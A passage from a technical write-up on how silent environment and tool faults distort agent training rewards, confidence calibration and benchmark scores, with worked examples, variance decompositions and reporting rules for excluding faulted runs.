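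The injected faults changed one value, 1% of values or every value that crossed the boundary. For example, some replaced a reward with zero, repeated the previous observation or ended an episode (the equivalent of a run) at the wrong time. None raised an error.

A rule that training must improve the score by a set amount caught at most one faulty run in ten, unless every value was wrong. Comparing the final score with those of ten fault-free training runs caught at most 21% of faulty runs. Testing the finished models in a clean environment didn't help much either, because 723 of the 728 models from faulty runs that had passed both earlier checks scored within or above the normal range.

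These results suggest that small faults often do little harm to the finished model but make the training record unreliable. When Gou and Lu set every reward to zero, the log for the pendulum task showed a perfect score, because 0 is the best possible score on that task. The models' actual scores were between −1,196 and −1,639.

The finding may not extend to language-model agents. Gou and Lu used tasks that give a reward at every step, and they warn that faults could do more damage when rewards are rare and runs are long. The AppWorld agent gets one reward after about 40 turns. Pu and colleagues attribute the plateau near 47 to silent corruption of the environment.

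The check that worked was a step ledger, in which the environment and the trainer each record what they sent and received at every step, and a program compares the two records. It caught the fault and identified the exact step in all 585 faulty runs where Gou and Lu used it, and it raised no false alarms in 81 runs without a boundary fault. On the pendulum task, it added about 3% to the training time. Gou and Lu also recommend counting episodes at the environment to expose errors in the trainer's own log.

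Such faults occur in widely used software. Version 1.3 of Gymnasium, a standard library of training environments, left the first reward of nearly every episode out of its statistics in one mode. *ClawGym II* notes a similar risk in agent training: a harness may retry a request in the background, so the full trajectory may not be on record when a request ends. Its software therefore waits for the records to settle before using a run.

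A ledger compares only what a tool returns with what the trainer receives. If the price tool returns $41.00 and the trainer receives $41.00, the check passes.

### Step labels as penalties

A reward for the whole run gives a sound step in a failed run the same training signal as the mistake. Sound steps also appear in successful runs, so the effects partly cancel out. Training on the faulty step alone would be more precise if that step were identified correctly. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) does this for teams of agents. When a run fails, a judge model finds the earliest harmful message, and the method builds contrasting pairs of messages around it for training. Another judge marks whether each later message went along with the error or worked against it.

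Even the best plain judges find the labelled step in only about four in ten long records. The effect on training depends on where the wrong answers fall. In runs of 29 steps, a judge that spreads its errors evenly penalizes each sound step in about 2% of runs and the real mistake in 40%, which is a usable signal. But if half of the errors land on the agent's final report, because the failure first becomes visible there, the judge penalizes the report in 30% of runs. The model would then learn to change how it reports almost as strongly as it learns to avoid the mistake.

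Judges do make systematic errors of this kind. In Zhu and Pu's test with sparse logs, nearly all the answers gave the most visible symptom as the cause. The reward models that Oh and colleagues tested, which score each step of a run, also did poorly at finding the decisive error. If the judge can't answer "environment", training would also penalise the agent's sound refusal in the no-invoice version of the filter order.

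Pu and colleagues avoid step-level rewards for a related reason. They argue that training on an imperfect substitute for success leads the model to optimise for the substitute. Their evidence is thin, since a reward with partial credit lowered the score by only 1.8 points, which is close to their measurement noise. Wu and colleagues found instead that rewarding only complete success was not the best choice for any of their three model sizes, although it was behind by only 1 to 3 points. In both studies, the partial credit came from fixed checks of the final result, so neither measures the harm done when a judge labels steps wrongly.

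It is safer to use a step label to choose where to restart. In step 3 of Agent-Reflex, a model diagnoses the first wrong turn, and the agent tries again from a point chosen using that diagnosis. The new attempt becomes a training example only if the environment confirms success, so a wrong label usually wastes a run but doesn't penalise a sound action. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) also turns errors into new training tasks, using a model that simulates realistic error messages. These tasks provide a training signal even when every run in a group has failed and GRPO alone would produce no update.

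## Separating environment noise from the model's own uncertainty

Environment faults distort confidence scores as well as rewards, because an agent that had good reason to be confident looks overconfident when a crash ends its run.

One confidence figure can't cover both whether the agent decided well on the information it had, which a developer wants to know, and whether the task will get done, which a user wants to know. The second also depends on the tools and servers. In the earlier illustration of the filter order without an invoice, there was a 2% chance that the filters really fit the budget. The agent can therefore be 98% sure that declining is right, and the user still ends up without filters.

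### A calibrated agent that looks overconfident

Suppose an agent completes 80% of its tasks when the tools work and always states a confidence of 80%. Faults then ruin 10% of its runs, whatever the agent does. It now succeeds in 0.90 × 0.80 = 72% of runs, so it looks 8 percentage points overconfident, although its judgement hasn't changed.

The Brier score gets worse too. This score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. For an agent that always states *c* and succeeds at rate *p*, it is:

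Brier score = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*c* − *p*)²

| | Tools always work | Faults ruin 10% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 80% | 80% |
| Observed success | 80% | 72% |
| *p*(1 − *p*) | 0.1600 | 0.2016 |
| (*c* − *p*)² | 0 | 0.0064 |
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.208 |

Most of the 0.048 increase comes from *p*(1 − *p*), because the outcomes have become harder to predict. Lowering the agent's confidence to 72% would reduce the increase by only 0.0064.

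Every figure in the right-hand column would be the same for an agent that has perfect tools, succeeds 72% of the time and reports 80% confidence. That agent's developer should work on the model's judgement, while the original agent's developer should repair the tools. Training the original agent to report 72% would make it underconfident once the tools were fixed.

### What happens to the score without the faulted runs

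Dropping every run that had a fault skews the remaining sample toward short runs because, as in training, faults ruin long runs more often. If each tool call has a 1% chance of a fault that ruins the run, faults ruin 5% of 5-call runs and 33% of 40-call runs (1 − 0.99⁴⁰).

Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks take 5 calls, and the agent solves 90% of them with working tools. The other half take 40 calls, and it solves 50% of those. Its true success rate is 70%.

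| Treatment of faulted runs | Short tasks | Long tasks | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 85.6% | 33.4% | 59.5% |
| Drop them and pool the rest | 90% | 50% | 73.5% |
| Drop them, then give each task equal weight | 90% | 50% | 70% |

Pooling the runs without a fault overstates the score because they include 95% of the short runs but only 67% of the long ones. Weighting each task equally corrects this, as long as every task has at least one such run.

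They don't correct the same bias within a task. If the agent takes a 5-call route half of the time and a 40-call route otherwise, 59% of the surviving runs will have taken the short route. An evaluator who knows the fault rate can weight surviving short runs by 1.05 and long ones by 1.49, the same way a trainer would correct rewards.

The 33% figure also depends on calls failing independently. If 1% of calls fail because a service is occasionally down for an entire run, only about 1% of runs fail, and long runs are no more likely to be affected than short ones. Counting the affected runs at each length is better than calculating them from the rate per call.

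Evaluators can also bias their estimate of how much scores vary if they keep only the runs in which the agent made a serious attempt, because this filter selects runs by their outcome. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses such a filter, which excludes, for example, runs in which the agent used the wrong specialist model. Because of the possible bias, the paper reports the variation with and without the filter.

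### Splitting the spread of the results

An evaluator who can't detect every fault can still estimate how much the environment contributes to the spread of the results. To do this, the evaluator sets up several environment instances for each task and has the agent attempt the task several times in each one. An instance is a fresh copy of the containers, servers and data, ideally on a different machine and at a different time.

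Let *Y* be the outcome of a run and *e* the instance. The law of total variance splits the spread of *Y* into two parts:

Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *e*)] + Var(E[*Y* | *e*])

The term E[Var(*Y* | *e*)] is the average variance among attempts in the same instance, which comes mainly from the model's varying choices. The term Var(E[*Y* | *e*]) is the variance of success rates across instances, which comes from the environment.

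Suppose one instance in ten is broken, and the agent always fails there but succeeds 80% of the time in the others. The total variance is 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.2016. The variance within instances is 0.9 × 0.16 = 0.1440, and the variance between instances is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8² = 0.0576. The environment therefore accounts for 29% of the total variance.

*The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) applies the same law to experiments in which a program repeatedly improves an agent. It separates the variance from evaluating one finished agent from the variance between the agents that different experiments produce. The evaluation variance still combines the effects of the choice of test tasks, the model's random sampling and the environment's randomness, so separating these would need a further split like the one above.

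With *M* attempts in each instance, an evaluator can estimate the two parts in three steps:

1. Calculate the success rate *s* in each instance.
2. Average *s*(1 − *s*) × *M*/(*M* − 1) over the instances. This estimates the variance within instances.
3. Calculate the variance of *s* across the instances and subtract the result of step 2 divided by *M*. This estimates the variance between instances.

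The subtraction matters because success rates from a few attempts differ by chance even in identical environments. With five attempts per instance, the rates in the example would have a variance of 0.0864, which is 50% higher than the variance due to the environment.

The estimate in step 3 can be negative when the environment's contribution is small. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) deals with the same problem in measuring AI models' preferences with several questionnaires and similar instruments. Its rule is to set a negative estimate to zero and report the change, because a negative value means that the design couldn't separate that source from noise. The source may still have an effect.

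Adding environment instances usually helps more than adding attempts in each one. If one in ten instances is broken on average, a sample of ten has a 35% chance of containing no broken ones, and the environment will then seem to contribute nothing.

The design also misses any fault that is the same in every instance. If the price tool always returns the same wrong price, $41.00, the variance between instances is zero, even though the tool caused all the failures.

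#### When the model and the environment interact

Some failures need a particular choice by the model and a particular environment. The Terminal-Bench task that asks for a Bayesian network is an example, because a tight memory limit only matters if the model installs the large set of packages. Suppose half of the instances have a tight limit, and the model chooses the large installation half of the time:

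| | Generous memory limit | Tight memory limit |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes the mathematics itself | Success | Success |
| Model installs the packages | Success | Crash |

The agent succeeds in 75% of runs, and the total variance is 0.1875. If the evaluator groups the runs by instance, the variance between groups is 0.0625, so a third of the variance seems to come from the environment and the rest from the model. If the evaluator groups them by the model's choice instead, a third seems to come from the model and the rest from the environment. The environment and the model each contribute 0.0625 on their own, and the remaining 0.0625 comes from their interaction.

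To isolate the combined effect of the model's choices and the environment, an evaluator would have to repeat the same choices in both environments. Fixing the random seed on a local model can do this until the tools return different results. The model then reads different text, so the same seed no longer produces the same choices. Most evaluators use hosted models, where they can't fix the seed reliably. In practice, the variance within instances therefore includes the combined effect, which makes the model look noisier than it is.

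The statistical model of leaderboards in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) has terms for the benchmark, the task, the model, the harness and combinations of these, but none for the environment instance, so differences between instances end up in the residual noise. The paper also points out that a condition affecting all models equally doesn't change how they compare. It would still change their calibration, because every agent's success rate would fall while its stated confidence stayed the same.

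### How large the environment's effect can be

Anthropic's engineers measured the effect of one environmental factor, resource limits, by running Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six settings, from strict enforcement of each task's recommended limits to no limits. They kept the Claude model, the harness and the tasks the same. The score was 6 percentage points higher without limits than under strict enforcement.

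| Setting | Runs with infrastructure errors | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Strict limits | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Three times the recommended resources | 2.1% | Within noise of the baseline |
| No limits | 0.5% | 6 points above the baseline |

Infrastructure errors fell by only 5.3 points, so avoided crashes can't explain the whole 6-point gain, even if every one had become a success. Most of the gain appeared above three times the recommended resources, where errors fell by another 1.6 points but the score rose by almost 4. Part of the gain came from an easier test, because the extra memory let the agent use approaches that had been impossible, such as installing large dependencies or running memory-intensive tests.

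Anthropic's engineers also observed that most of the runs that crashed under strict limits would have failed anyway. The earlier calibration example instead assumed that faults were equally likely in runs that would succeed and runs that would fail. Suppose the agent would succeed in 80% of runs if the servers always worked, but 10% of runs crash, and only 20% of those would otherwise have succeeded. Counting the crashes as failures gives a score of 78%, while dropping them gives 87%. Dropping them is now less accurate and makes a calibrated agent look underconfident.

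The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. In a test of 227 problems with ten attempts each, raising memory to five times the baseline increased the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises distrusting leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups. The engineers also noticed that pass rates seemed to change with the time of day, possibly because of traffic on the model's servers, but they didn't measure this.

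Terminal-Bench 4.0 uses Anthropic's method to set its limits. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which leading models rarely or never reach. It has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0, and those that remain are mostly refusals by the model and runs that exceed the model's output limit.

An evaluator who dropped all of these remaining errors as infrastructure noise would remove the model's own behaviour from the results. Errors from the output limit are harder to classify. Claude Sonnet 5 hit the limit while using 21.6 billion tokens on the benchmark, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. The maintainers had not switched on a setting that allows longer outputs, so both the model's wordiness and the harness's configuration contributed.

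#### Sixty thousand coding runs

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured the total run-to-run noise on SWE-bench Verified in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They ran all 12 combinations of three open models, two harnesses and two temperature settings ten times each on all 500 tasks, for 60,000 task attempts. Within a combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and a single run could have scored anywhere between them.

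Setting the temperature to 0 didn't remove the noise. For one model and harness, the standard deviation of the score rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points. The researchers calculated that, at the median noise level, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs of the whole benchmark per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36.

Their figures also give a rough estimate of how much of the spread in outcomes is noise. The model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the 500 tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs of the benchmark. If the noise is independent from task to task, the average variance within a task is 500 × 0.015² ≈ 0.11. The variance of all the individual outcomes is 0.344 × 0.656 ≈ 0.23. So about half of the spread comes from some tasks being harder than others, and the other half from the same agent getting different results on the same task. Ten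 runs give only an approximate standard deviation, so the split is approximate too.

This half combines model noise and environment noise, and the study doesn't separate them. For DeepSWE-preview in one harness, pairs of runs first differed a median of 5 tokens after the prompt at the model's usual temperature and 56 tokens after it at temperature 0. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, another model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first run searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the task. No tool had returned anything when the runs diverged, so the tools can't have caused the first difference, though they may have added to later ones.

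*SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks in real business software, goes further and attributes the variation to the agent. It resets the software to the same state before every run, and one model's score on one task still ranged from 0 to 0.679 across runs. The reset rules out leftover data as the cause, but it doesn't control server load during a run, so some of the variation could still come from the environment.

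#### The company that serves the model

The service that runs an agent's model can be faulty. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, the research organisation Epoch AI compared providers, the companies that run open models on their servers and sell access to them. It tested several models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions, and averaged four runs for each provider. One model, GLM-4.6, scored about 80% through the best of 15 providers and below 40% through the worst, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*.

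Some of the providers' faults were obvious, such as rate-limit errors. Others could be mistaken for model errors. Several providers returned empty or cut-off answers, and some enforced a lower output limit than they advertised. In one case, the setting for how long the model should reason never reached it, so the model performed the same at all three levels. GPQA Diamond needs only one answer per question, while an agent calls the model many times in a run and so has more chances to encounter such a fault.

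Epoch AI handles these errors differently depending on the purpose. In the provider comparison, it retried each failed request up to three times and counted the question as wrong if the retries also failed, because it wanted to measure how providers affect the results. For its published model scores, it clears the errors first, except in extreme cases. The first rule fits the user's question, and the second fits the developer's.

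### How uncertainty methods treat tool outputs

Most methods for estimating a model's uncertainty were designed for a single answer to a single question, without tools. In their survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) list tools and the environment as a separate source of uncertainty, which they argue can't be estimated by looking inside the model. A model may be certain that it should decline an order at $41.00 but have no information about whether that price is correct. The right response also depends on where the uncertainty comes from. If a request is unclear, the agent should ask the user, and if a tool is unreliable, it should query the tool again or check another source.

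Lin and colleagues also show why multiplying an agent's confidence in each step can give the wrong confidence for the whole run. Suppose two steps each succeed half of the time. If the same coin toss decides both, they succeed together half of the time, but multiplying gives a quarter. Tool outages can also make steps succeed or fail together. If a server is down for 10% of runs and each run calls it ten times, each call works 90% of the time. Multiplying gives about 35%, but all ten calls work in 90% of runs.

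*SAUP* (2024) weights each step's uncertainty according to the situation, then combines the weighted values into one figure for the run. One version learns the weights from hand-labelled examples. The method assumes that each step's uncertainty is measured accurately, which is doubtful when a tool returns a believable wrong value such as $41.00. The model can continue confidently from that value, so the step looks safe whatever its weight.

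*UProp* (2025) divides the uncertainty of a decision into an intrinsic part and an extrinsic part. The extrinsic part is uncertainty inherited from earlier decisions in the run, not uncertainty about the environment. The method estimates it by sampling from the model repeatedly, which shows how the model's choices vary but not how often the price tool is wrong.

Other methods learn to predict whether a run will succeed. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) uses features of the whole run, such as how uncertain the model was in its early steps and how its confidence changed. It lists noise from the environment as one of the difficulties. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, use the model's internal activations during command-line, database and Python tasks. Activations can help detect a tool fault only if the fault changes how the model processes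 the result.

A predictor trained on final outcomes also learns from environment faults. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter agent to state, after every action, the probability that the whole run would succeed. Every step in a run gets the run's outcome *Y* as its label, and the reward for a stated confidence *c* is 1 − (*c* − *Y*)². On average, this reward is highest when *c* equals the true probability of success. On ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks, the average gap between confidence and success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12.

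In the worked example, this training would teach the agent to state 72%, or 80% if the trainer quarantined the faulted runs first. The trainer therefore has to decide which question the agent should answer before deciding what to do with those runs.

In Hathidara's further tests, the trained agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it had trouble telling a good attempt at a task from a bad one. This suggests that such an agent could probably learn to be less confident on tasks that depend on an unreliable tool. But a random crash in one attempt gives no warning, so it could only lower its confidence on all attempts.

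#### Attempts to separate the two

Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, give tool outputs a term of their own. They add up the uncertainty of a run as follows, leaving out the initial request:

*U*(run) = sum over all steps of [ *U*(action) + *U*(observation) ]

This formula separates the agent's uncertainty from the environment's, but the observation term, which covers whatever the tool or the user returns, is hard to estimate. When the researchers used the agent's own model to estimate how predictable the simulated customer's messages were, its estimates differed clearly from those of the model that had written the messages. They tested only user messages, and they state that their framework may not suit unreliable tool outputs.

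Even a perfect estimate of the observation term wouldn't reveal a fault. Unpredictable results, such as a new price, are often correct, and a broken tool that always returns $41.00 would have a term of zero because its output is perfectly predictable.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, come closer to a calibration study that excludes causes of failure outside the agent. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing a task. One benchmark was the airline part of TAU-bench, where an earlier study had found errors in 24 of the 50 tasks. They compared results on all 50 tasks with results on the 26 sound ones. Predictability improved for almost all agents on the sound tasks, and calibration improved most. They explain that an agent can wrongly appear overconfident when it confidently solves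 a task but the answer key is wrong.

The same reasoning applies to a broken tool, but Rabanser and colleagues treat tool faults differently. They inject faults, such as failed tool calls, with a probability of 20% and compare accuracy with and without them to get a separate robustness score. Most models scored close to the maximum. The agents evidently recovered from most of these faults, so many more runs can contain a fault than fail because of one.

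A more direct test would be to inject faults, record which runs they affected, and calculate calibration with and without those runs. The agent would also report separate figures for its confidence in its own decisions and its confidence that the task is done.

### Reporting both numbers and the exclusion rule

An evaluator can answer both questions by reporting the success rate and calibration figures for all runs and again for only the runs without a fault. In the invented results below, faults occurred in 200 of 1,000 runs, and the agent recovered in 80 of those 200.

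| | All runs | Runs without a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,000 | 800 |
| Successes | 720 | 640 |
| Success rate | 72% | 80% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 80% |
| Brier score | 0.208 | 0.160 |

The second column depends on the exclusion rule, which should apply to passes as well as failures. If the evaluator dropped only the 120 faulted runs that failed and kept the 80 that passed, the success rate would be 720 out of 880, or 82%, which is higher than the agent's true rate with working tools.

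The report should include enough detail for someone else to apply the same rule:

1. Define which events count as environment faults, and write the definition before looking at the grades. A crash that the agent caused stays in as a failure.
2. State how many runs the rule removed from each task, and list any task that has no runs left.
3. Say whether the harness retried after a fault, and how often.
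4. Give the guaranteed memory, the limit at which the system kills a container, the time limit, the harness version and the model's provider.
5. Run the whole set again if any of the resource limits change. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench now treat such a change as a new major version for this reason.

When tasks are missing from an evaluation, its result should be a range instead of a single score. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure problems. If a model solved 70% of the 477, its score on all 500 would be between 66.8% and 71.4%, a range wider than many of the gaps between models on a leaderboard. The exact score would depend on how many of the other 23 tasks the model solved.

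The developer can estimate a user's chance of getting a task done by combining the agent's confidence with a fault rate from the logs. If an agent is 80% sure of its decisions and each call has a 1% chance of a fault that ruins the run, the chance of success is 0.80 × 0.99⁵ ≈ 76% for a 5-call task and 0.80 × 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 54% for a 40-call task. The agent can't supply the fault rate because it sees only its own run. The multiplication assumes that faults are no more likely on hard tasks, which the developer can check in the same logs.

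The column for runs without a fault is only as accurate as the fault detection. If faults ruin 10% of runs, as in the first example, and the evaluator notices only half of them because the rest are silent, the remaining runs succeed 0.72 / 0.95 ≈ 76% of the time, and the agent still looks 4 points overconfident. By checking a random sample of the remaining failures by hand, the evaluator can estimate how many silent faults the rule missed and report that number beside the success rate.
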